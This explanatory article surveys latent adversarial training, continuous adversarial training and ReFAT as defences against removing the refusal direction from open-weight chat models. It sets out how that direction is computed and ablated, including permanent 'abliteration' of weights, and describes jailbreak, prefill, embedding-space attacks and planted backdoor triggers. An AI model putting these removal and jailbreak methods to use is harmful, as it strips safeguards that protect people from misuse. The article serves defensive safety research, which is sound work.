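# Latent adversarial training as a defence against refusal-feature ablation

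## Refusal directions, how they are removed, and what a defence must withstand

Latent adversarial training aims to make neural networks more robust. An adversary perturbs the network's internal activations during training, and the network learns to behave correctly despite the perturbation. Researchers apply it to chat models to make their refusal of harmful requests harder to remove. Refusal-feature ablation is one of the easiest ways to remove refusal. The attacker deletes a single direction from the model's activations, and the model then answers many requests it would otherwise have declined. The attack needs access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), so it mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

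### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples of the behaviour they want. To teach refusal, they pair harmful requests with replies that decline them, and training adjusts the model's weights until those replies become probable. A model trained only on such pairs would drift towards refusing everything, so developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes training on 5,000 requests of each kind, plus 150 that sound risky but are harmless.

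This recipe does not specify how the model should arrive at a refusal internally. Seeing what it tends to learn requires looking at the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all chat models, is a stack of layers. Each token has a vector (4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B) that passes up through the stack. Every layer takes the vector as input and adds two updates to it, one from an attention module, which draws on other tokens, and one from a small feed-forward network. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation there. Because layers only add to the vector, each layer's updates stay available to the layers above unless one of them cancels them. The most relevant position for refusal is the last token of the user's turn, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun to reply.

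### The refusal direction and its removal

Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, run the model on both, and record the activation at that last token. The refusal direction at layer *l* is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\,\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\,\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)$$

Averaging removes most of what is particular to single prompts and leaves the difference between the two groups. The calculation takes a few hundred runs of the model, without training or gradients. Yu and colleagues, who call the result the refusal feature, sampled 500 instructions from each of two public datasets.

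Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be this vector scaled to length one. The component of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ along it is the single number $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}$, and ablation subtracts exactly that much of the direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}$$

If an activation has component 5 along the refusal direction, the formula subtracts $5\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and the component becomes 0. The edit leaves everything orthogonal to that direction unchanged. It therefore affects only one of thousands of dimensions, which helps explain why the model can remain fluent afterwards.

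Yu and colleagues' attack sets the component along the refusal direction to its average over harmless prompts, since that average need not be zero. If it were 1, a component of 5 would become 1. In their early small-scale trials, performance dropped markedly when they set the component to zero. "Ablation" may therefore refer to different edits in different papers.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single difference-in-means direction that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The addition result is important because removal alone could have worked by damaging something that refusal depends on. Since adding the direction also produces refusals, it seems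 much more likely to be the refusal signal itself.

The effectiveness of removing the refusal direction varies by model. Yu and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from three undefended models. Compared with no attack, ablation raised this share from 10.4% to 53.3% on Llama-3-8B, from 41.1% to 85.6% on Mistral-7B, and from 28.7% to 92.8% on Gemma-7B. They also argue that jailbreaks written as ordinary prompts work by suppressing the same direction. However, the single direction is an approximation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

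An attacker can remove the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ in two ways. The first is to run extra code that subtracts it from the residual stream at each layer while the model generates text. This leaves the weight file unchanged, so the effect ends when the code stops running. The second, often called abliteration, is permanent. The attacker replaces every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $(I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top)W$. The edited matrices produce no output along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, so the residual stream never gains a component in that direction. For one fixed direction, the two methods are mathematically equivalent, but abliteration produces an ordinary model file that the attacker can publish and others can run without knowing anything about refusal directions.

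### What open weights give an attacker

A company that serves a model over the internet can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable an external filter on a model they run themselves, and that nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update of its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month by the paper's count. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the attacker can also modify.

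*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes and benchmarks defences against abliteration, describes an attacker who has the model's weights, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited offline computing time. The attacker measures the refusal direction and chooses the layer at which to remove it, how strongly to remove it, and how many directions to take out. The defender acts once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. Because the attacker can try many configurations and keep the best, any defence should be judged by its score against the strongest attack that still leaves the model coherent, rather than by an average over attacks, which can hide a successful one.

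Ablation is only one of many ways to tamper with a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says worst-case analysis should also include fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and inserting backdoors. It says current safeguards typically fail across this range. Besides ablation, three attacks matter most for judging latent adversarial defences.

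An embedding-space attack changes the model's input but not its weights. A model normally converts each token into a vector before the first layer. An attacker who has the weights can skip the tokens, feed in vectors directly, and adjust them by gradient descent until a harmful answer becomes likely. These vectors need not correspond to any real word.

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, worded as agreement to the request, and the model continues from there. This requires no gradients or edits to the model, only control over how the reply begins, which anyone running the model locally has.

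Harmful fine-tuning is a more thorough form of tampering, in which the attacker resumes training on harmful examples until the model stops refusing. The attacker needs such examples and enough computing power for a training run, which can change the whole model. Brugere and colleagues class it as a separate threat and leave it out of their main benchmark, so a good result there is little evidence that a defence can withstand harmful fine-tuning.

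### What a defence can aim at

With enough fine-tuning on enough data, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model, as Casper and colleagues concede, so a practical defence can only hope to make the job "sufficiently onerous". Brugere and colleagues likewise say that their method makes attacks harder, and they disclaim any proof that attacks are impossible. A defence may force the attacker to use more data, computing time or skill. It may also prevent the attacker from removing refusal without wrecking the model's abilities, which would leave the attacker with little gain.

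How much safety a defence adds by making safeguards harder to remove depends on the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the danger comes from highly motivated malicious actors. Even a moderate obstacle should therefore help against casual misuse. But one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the edited model for everyone else, and after that it matters little whether the removal took a few minutes or a day. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models already exist whose makers fine-tuned them specifically to disable safeguards.

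One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly than modifying a finished model. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to create lasting safeguards when it removes whole scientific domains, but not when it targets simpler propensities such as refusal. A developer who wants refusal to last therefore has to train for it.

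A defence must make attacks harder while keeping the model useful to everyone else. A model that refuses every request or answers in gibberish gets an excellent safety score. In the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, a defence named AMRA, which disguises refusal activations under random aliases, lowered the harm score of the small model Gemma-2-2B to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 17% of the model's replies directly answered the question asked.

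### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Additional ordinary refusal training does not reliably defend against ablation. Yu and colleagues tried it on their three models, and the share of harmful answers under ablation fell from 53.3% to 50.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 85.6% to 70.0% on Mistral-7B. Gemma-7B improved much more, from 92.8% to 44.2%, but that share is still high. The training takes place in undisturbed conditions, so it does not reward a way of refusing that survives tampering.

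Adversarial training supplies the disturbance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work builds on, for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct output, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ in an allowed set $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defence, which chooses weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. In practice, training alternates between a few steps of gradient ascent on the perturbation and one step of gradient descent on the weights. For refusal, $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ is a reply that declines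 it.

If training drove the worst-case loss to nearly zero, no perturbation in $S$ could fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside $S$, and it holds only if the inner search finds the worst case. As evidence that it does, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and kept reaching similar loss values. But training fell well short of near-zero loss on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, where their best network classified only 46% of the images correctly under the strongest attacks they tested.

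For language models, $S$ is hard to choose because tokens are discrete, so a gradient cannot change a word slightly, and there are too many possible jailbreak prompts to list. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) instead add $\delta$ to the activations of a hidden layer and keep the rest of the formula the same. They argue that any attack through the input can affect the output only by changing activations, and that hidden layers hold a compressed, more abstract description of the input, in which very different prompts may produce much the same internal state. An adversary that perturbs the activations directly can produce that state without knowing the prompt that would lead to it, and can also produce states that no prompt would ever cause. Training against it may therefore cover attacks that nobody has thought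 of, provided that their internal effects fall within the allowed perturbations.

The early evidence for this was stronger on images than on text. Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training on inputs, using attacks absent from training, and scored each method by its trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The latent method's improvement was 68% greater on ImageNet photographs and 1.1% greater on a text-classification task. In some configurations, both methods made a language model more susceptible to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted earlier.

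Casper and colleagues' threat model also excludes the attacker described above, who has access to the model's activations. They state that they do not aim to resist attackers with such access; they perturb activations to prepare the model for unknown inputs. Whether a technique meant for unforeseen prompts also withstands direct tampering has to be tested, and depends on how closely the inner adversary, the procedure that perturbs activations during training, resembles the attack.

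### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that receive an answer judged harmful, so lower is safer. The rate depends on how replies are judged. Yu and colleagues average the verdicts of three classifier models, while some earlier work only searched replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Searching for phrases tends to overstate success because a reply can avoid them and still contain nothing harmful.

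A harm score is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far a reply complies with a harmful request. Papers usually report the mean. A mean of 0.5 could come from full compliance with half the requests or partial compliance with all of them, so it is not equivalent to an attack success rate (ASR) of 50%.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, usually ones that look risky. The XSTest benchmark consists largely of such requests, for example a question about how to kill a Python process. Some papers instead report the compliance rate, for which higher is better. Undefended Llama-3-8B complied with 97.2% of the XSTest requests that Yu and colleagues held out.

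Two benchmarks serve as proxies for general ability. MMLU consists of four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. Brugere and colleagues report MMLU scores as a fraction of the undefended model's score. In MT-Bench, the model answers open-ended questions over two turns, and another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. MMLU can miss serious damage because a model may still pick the right letter after it has started answering ordinary questions evasively or repetitively, so Brugere and colleagues also use a judge model to check whether replies are coherent and address the question.

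## Training against a searched perturbation: latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the min-max problem to a model's hidden activations.

### The training loop

Divide the model at a chosen layer. The lower part, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the upper part, $g$, turns those activations into probabilities for the next token. Undisturbed, the model computes $g(f(x))$. The inner adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ at the cut, so the model computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$ instead. One update of the weights goes like this:

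1. Draw a batch of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Targeted LAT also pairs each request with a harmful answer.
2. Freeze the weights, run the requests through $f$, and add a perturbation to the activations of each one.
3. Compute the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the perturbation, which shows how to change it to make refusal less likely. Move the perturbation that way, shrink it if it has grown past the norm limit, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
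4. Hold the perturbation fixed, unfreeze the weights, and adjust them so that the refusal becomes more likely in spite of it.
5. Train on harmless requests as well, with no perturbation, so that the model keeps answering them.

The developer then discards the perturbations and searches again for the next batch, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer work. The finished model is an ordinary chat model that runs without any added noise or code.

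### Projected gradient descent

The search in step 3 normally uses projected gradient descent, which alternates between a gradient step and a correction. The gradient step ignores the norm limit:

$$\tilde{\delta} = \delta - \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta} L_{\text{attack}}$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets better, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The correction, or projection, brings the result back within the limit $\epsilon$ if it has gone too far:

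$$\delta \leftarrow \tilde{\delta}\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\tilde{\delta}\rVert_2}\right)$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the perturbation's length is limited to 1. The current perturbation is (0.2, 0.6), and the gradient step adds (1.0, 1.0), giving a proposed perturbation of (1.2, 1.6). Its length is $\sqrt{1.44+2.56}=2$, twice the limit, so the projection halves both numbers to get (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction. If the proposed perturbation had been shorter than 1, the projection would not have changed it.

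The length here is Euclidean (the $L_2$ norm). A different norm would allow a different set of perturbations. If the limit were instead 1 on each coordinate, a perturbation of a 4,096-number activation could reach a Euclidean length of 64. A claim that a model is robust to latent perturbations therefore means little unless it gives both the norm and the radius, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes both part of the robustness specification.

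### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

In their 2024 paper on LAT, Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary, which pushes the model away from the correct output without aiming at any particular wrong one:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This needs only examples of good behaviour. For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples alone while the adversary perturbed layer 4 of 32, and measured how far the model forgot the undesirable text. On BeaverTails, LAT gave a better trade-off between forgetting bad text and keeping good text than perturbing the input embeddings did. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the results of all methods lay roughly on a single line, which they attributed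 to the similarity between preferred and rejected replies. They did not test jailbreaks.

An untargeted adversary has an easy way to succeed that has little to do with safety. It can make a refusal unlikely by making the model produce nonsense, and training against that teaches the model to stay coherent more than to resist compliance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for language models. Each training example holds a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. Write $P_\delta(y)$ for the probability of the refusal when the perturbation is active, and $P_\delta(\tilde{y})$ for that of the harmful answer. The adversary minimises

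$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(\tilde{y}) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

and the defence uses the same expression with the two completions swapped:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(y) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(\tilde{y})\big)$$

The defence loss is the sum of a "toward" term, $-\log P_\delta(y)$, and an "away" term, $-\log(1-P_\delta(\tilde{y}))$. Minimising the first makes the refusal $y$ more likely, and minimising the second makes the harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ less likely. For example, if each completion is a single token and the perturbed model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer 0.6, the loss is about 3.2. If an update moves those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05, the loss drops to about 0.3.

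The attack and defence losses oppose each other, but one is not the exact negative of the other. Targeted LAT is therefore not strictly the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, and a low defence loss does not measure the worst case even if the search for $\delta$ is perfect.

A third loss protects ordinary behaviour, and the developer computes it with no perturbation present. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two forms on benign conversations from the UltraChat dataset. One is plain fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the dataset's own answers. The other penalises any difference between the new model's next-token probabilities and those of a frozen copy of the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

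$$L_{\text{benign}} = \sum_{x\sim D_b}\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

They used plain fine-tuning for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, and found that the penalty generally worked better. Their explanation is that a capable model may already write better answers than the dataset contains, in which case fine-tuning on the dataset makes its answers worse, while the penalty only keeps it close to its original behaviour.

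Sheshadri and colleagues also compared the two kinds of adversary on Llama-3-8B. Training against the untargeted adversary reduced general performance less. Under most attacks, the resulting model was about as robust as the one trained against the targeted adversary, or slightly less so. It was much less robust to prefill attacks and to GCG, a gradient-guided search for a string of tokens that breaks refusal when added to the request.

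### The same idea applied to input embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) moves the perturbation to the very bottom of the model. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. In the notation above, $f$ shrinks to the table that converts tokens into vectors, and $g$ is the entire transformer. A prompt of $n$ tokens becomes

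$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\ \ldots,\ E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

so every token has its own perturbation and its own limit. The search is targeted, like that of Sheshadri and colleagues, and the training loss again has toward, away and benign terms.

CAT was designed to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. An earlier method, R2D2, trains against token strings found by GCG, each of which takes thousands of passes through the model to find. CAT needs ten forward and ten backward passes for each perturbation. In the paper's tests, CAT often helped against attacks made of real words, even though a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word. GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, and that of AutoDAN, which evolves fluent jailbreak prompts, fell from 65% to 0%. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps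 rewriting the request until it works, still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. Each rate is based on only 40 requests, so a single request changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

The CAT and LAT papers differ on the away term. Xhonneux and colleagues penalise the log-probability of the harmful answer directly. This has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it, and in early trials it tended to dominate. Models trained too far on it stopped answering benign requests, so they added a cutoff beyond which reducing it further has almost no effect on the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues successfully used $-\log(1-P)$, which flattens out by itself once the harmful answer is unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that form too but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Neither choice seems safe to copy into a new setup without a trial run.

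The method has changed little since. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still formulates continuous adversarial training (CAT) as an adversarial loss plus a utility loss, with projected gradient descent as the usual way to search for the perturbation.

### Choosing the settings

According to both LAT papers, the method is hard to configure. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than adversarial training on inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all mattered a good deal. They also had to handle numerical errors to keep training stable.

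**Layers.** Casper and colleagues got their best results from perturbing fairly early layers, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2. Perturbing the residual stream worked better than perturbing the internal quantities of the attention modules. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing several layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They used four layers spaced evenly through the network, which for jailbreaks were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

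If the adversary perturbs only one layer, the model may learn to repair the damage in the layers just above it and remain fragile elsewhere. Each perturbed layer has its own limit on perturbation size, so adding layers without lowering that limit makes the attack stronger. A perturbation near the top leaves the model few layers in which to correct it.

When the limit on the perturbation's size is near zero, the adversary can hardly affect the output, and the procedure becomes ordinary refusal training. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this extreme using CAPO, a variant of CAT that replaces the benign data with a comparison against the original model. CAPO training lowered GCG's success rate on the small model Gemma-2B by 2.5 percentage points (one request out of 40) without any perturbation, and by 62.5 points with a perturbation found in a single step.

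If the limit is too large, the adversary can overwrite the information the activations hold about the request. A model that can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones can satisfy the defence loss only by refusing both. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a related failure in experiments on unlearning, which aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. When they perturbed activations two layers below the layer whose activations they were training, they had to use a smaller limit, because otherwise the adversary stopped the model from unlearning at all.

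There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. Casper and colleagues concede that the perturbation size is difficult to interpret. They tried scaling the limit by how much each activation normally varies, and saw no clear difference. Xhonneux and colleagues set theirs at 0.05 times the average length of a token embedding for Mistral-7B and 0.075 times for Zephyr-7B. They then trained seven Gemma models with varied settings, which ranged from highly robust but useless to less robust than the original. Their paper gives two incompatible accounts of the limit's effect. The main text associates larger limits with more robustness and less utility, while an appendix describes the MMLU score rising from 0 to about 0.39 as the limit grew from 0.0125 to 0.1. A developer therefore has to run a sweep, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for every experiment.

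Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the number of steps largely determines how much compute training takes. A search that stops too early leaves stronger perturbations within the same limit untried, and the model may become robust only to weak ones. CAT uses ten steps. Using CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single step as long as the whole limit, and found robustness comparable to that of ten steps, with a slightly greater loss of utility. They measured the one-step model's robustness only against GCG, so this is weak evidence for using fewer steps.

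Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions, not those of the reply. The adversary optimises for the harmful answer while the model trains on the refusal, so a perturbation fitted to the words of one reply would not line up with the words of the other. If the adversary perturbed too few prompt positions, later layers could use attention to recover the nature of the request from the untouched tokens, and the attack would be too weak for the model to learn much from it.

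**Benign data.** CAT uses seven benign examples for every harmful one, or 56 and 8 in a batch of 64. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the developers of R2D2 found that too little benign data leads to blanket refusal. With too much, each batch has few harmful examples, so the model needs more training to get the same result. The wording of the benign requests also matters. Standard sets of harmful requests consist mostly of blunt commands, and a model can learn to refuse that style. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but, when asked politely, would both tell a story and explain how to build a bomb.

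### The jailbreak experiments of 2024

Sheshadri and colleagues built their training set mostly from model outputs. They generated harmful requests with Mistral-7B, harmful answers with Zephyr-7B-Beta (a model tuned to be helpful), and refusals with Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared several recipes. The baseline was refusal training with toward and away terms but no adversary. The full recipe added adversaries in the embeddings and the four hidden layers.

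They tested each model with plain harmful requests and five attacks. Three of these, PAIR, GCG and prefill attacks, are described above. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-guided search for tokens. The many-shot attack, here combined with GCG, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, judged the replies. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs for the two trained versions.

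| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The full recipe has the lowest attack success rate in every row, though it is tied with refusal training alone on plain requests. A good part of the improvement comes from refusal training, which cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%. Adding the adversaries then halved that rate. The adversaries made the clearest difference against PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training alone. The full recipe lowered the model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%.

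The Llama-3 comparison doesn't include a version trained with the embedding adversary alone, so it can't show how much the latent adversary contributes. On Llama-2, training with the embedding adversary alone already kept attack success rates to 3.0% for PAIR, 4.3% for prefill attacks and 1.9% for GCG. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding the latent adversary gave the best robustness on average, but these low rates left little room for improvement. The full recipe also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

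The absolute rates depend heavily on the grader. When Sheshadri and colleagues regraded the replies with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, PAIR's success rate on the undefended Llama-3 rose from 8.9% to 54.0%, though the ordering of the methods stayed broadly the same. The researchers also estimate from manual checks that, in some cases, most of the replies StrongREJECT marked as successful attacks were false positives. Their manual attacks on the trained Llama-3 sometimes worked, for example when they put the harmful question inside an innocent one about history homework.

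An outside test gave a similar but weaker result. Sheshadri and colleagues released their trained Llama-3-8B, and Yu and colleagues attacked it with 400 requests from two standard collections. They judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier, a version of StrongREJECT, and Llama Guard 2. GCG's success rate fell from 27.1% on the undefended model to 9.1%, and PAIR's fell from 29.9% to 20.7%. Yu and colleagues also tried refusal training on their own data, which barely changed either rate. This supports the claim that the adversaries help, though the two models were trained on different data.

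All of these attacks work through the prompt or the start of the reply. The models are also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters each, and by now old.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove backdoors and to unlearn knowledge. They took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, secret trigger phrases that switch off refusal, and tried to remove them without knowing the triggers. Preference training alone did little, but adding a latent adversary succeeded in all five models. For one trigger, the triggered replies scored −12.9 on a reward model for harmlessness before training, −8.7 after preference training and 2.7 with the latent adversary. In experiments on unlearning the Harry Potter books and hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, the adversary usually made the forgetting more thorough but reduced general ability slightly. Brief retraining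 still restored much of the hazardous knowledge.

### Why a norm limit need not cover ablation

A model trained with LAT has practised against perturbations up to length $\epsilon$. Ablation has no such limit. It subtracts $\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}$ from the activation $\mathbf{h}$, which moves it by a distance of

$$\lVert\mathbf{h}'-\mathbf{h}\rVert_2 = |\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}|$$

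Ablation moves an activation by the size of its component along the refusal direction. If that component is 5, ablating it to zero moves the activation by 5, and resetting it to its average on harmless prompts, say 1, moves the activation by 4. Both edits are far larger than any perturbation used in training if the training limit was 1, but both fall within a limit of 6. A developer can check which case applies by measuring the component on harmful prompts at each perturbed layer and comparing it with that layer's limit.

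Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their CAT models in embedding space, once within the training limit and once with no limit. The trained models resisted the limited attack better than the originals did, but the unlimited attack broke every CAT model.

A large enough limit would still leave two gaps. First, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only four layers, at the positions of the prompt, so the layers in between can write the refusal signal back into the residual stream. Ablation removes the signal at every layer, for the tokens of the reply as well as the prompt, so learning to restore it does not help the model. Second, the search follows the gradient to whatever perturbation works best at that moment, which may not be the one that removes the refusal direction. A model can therefore become robust to the perturbations the search finds without ever being trained against that one.

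LAT may still help somewhat, since training a model to refuse under many perturbations could make it rely less on any one direction. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the released LAT model gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests under ablation, compared with 53.3% for the undefended model. Raising the perturbation limit enough to cover ablation would also let the adversary move activations just as far in every other direction, so the model would have to withstand all of those perturbations to withstand ablation.

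## Training with the refusal direction removed: ReFAT

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the gradient search of latent adversarial training (LAT) with a fixed edit. The developer removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. This is the only edit ReFAT trains the model against, and LAT's search may miss it.

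Yu and colleagues presented ReFAT as a low-compute defence against attacks in general, including jailbreak prompts. They argue that successful jailbreak prompts work by pushing activations against the refusal direction. If so, a developer can imitate all of these prompts by removing the direction, without generating any. They also argue that removing it comes close to the worst perturbation an adversary could find.

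### Whether jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues took 400 malicious requests from HarmBench and modified them with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks, a fixed set of templates written by people. They kept the modified prompts that HarmBench's classifier judged successful, and measured how far each attack $A$ had moved the activations on average at layer *l*:

$$\mathbf{s}_A^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(A(x)) - \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(x)\big]$$

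Here $x$ is the original request and $A(x)$ the modified one. They compared this shift with the reversed refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As a baseline, they split the pooled harmful and harmless prompts at random into two groups and used the difference between the group averages as the direction. In all but the earliest layers of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the shifts from all four attacks had a cosine similarity with the reversed refusal direction well above this baseline.

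This evidence is suggestive, but the controls are weak. The analysis covers only successful attacks, so it can't show whether failed ones moved activations the same way. The refusal direction also comes from two quite different datasets, AdvBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for harmless ones. AdvBench consists of blunt commands, so part of the difference may be style. Any rewording that makes a request less blunt could therefore move its activations towards those for Alpaca. The same requests with harmless text of similar length added would have been a better comparison than a random split.

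Yu and colleagues then intervened directly. They ran the successful jailbreak prompts again, but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average over the original harmful requests:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h} + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{original}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}(x)$$

Suppose the original requests have an average component of 4.8 along the refusal direction, and an attack lowers one request's component to 1.5. The edit sets it to 4.8 and leaves everything else unchanged. With this edit, the success rates of all four attacks fell sharply on all three models. Yu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks in general work by ablating the refusal direction.

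However, a large component along this direction may cause refusal whatever the prompt. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, made a similar edit to Llama-3-8B at a single layer near the middle. When they set the component to its average on harmful prompts, the model refused to list five things to keep in mind when considering a career change. If the edit can make the model refuse a harmless request, it can also block a jailbreak that works in some other way. Restoring the direction on harmless requests and counting the refusals would have shown how serious this problem is.

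Yu and colleagues checked whether the edit damages general ability. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.8 points and MT-Bench scores by at most 0.17. But the results table labels the edited models "+RFA", their abbreviation for removing the direction, while the accompanying text refers to the formula for restoring it. The table tests restoration only if the text is right. In that case, the nearly unchanged MT-Bench scores suggest that restoration seldom makes the models refuse ordinary questions, which would weaken the objection. Marshall and colleagues also found that the edit controls refusal almost completely only when it pushes the component somewhat beyond the harmful average, so restoring it to the average may block only some harmless requests.

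### The worst-case claim

To argue that removal approximates the worst perturbation, Yu and colleagues define a safety score for a harmful request with a refusal $y_r$ and a compliant answer $y_c$:

$$z = \frac{\log P(y_r)}{\log P(y_c)}$$

For each HarmBench request that a model refused when asked directly, Yu and colleagues added a vector of length one to the residual stream across all layers and computed the score. They did this with 99 random vectors and with the refusal direction from a given layer, then ranked the 100 results. A rank of 100 means no random vector gave a lower score than the refusal direction. They found that directions from the last few layers ranked high, and concluded that removing the refusal direction can stand in for a worst-case attack.

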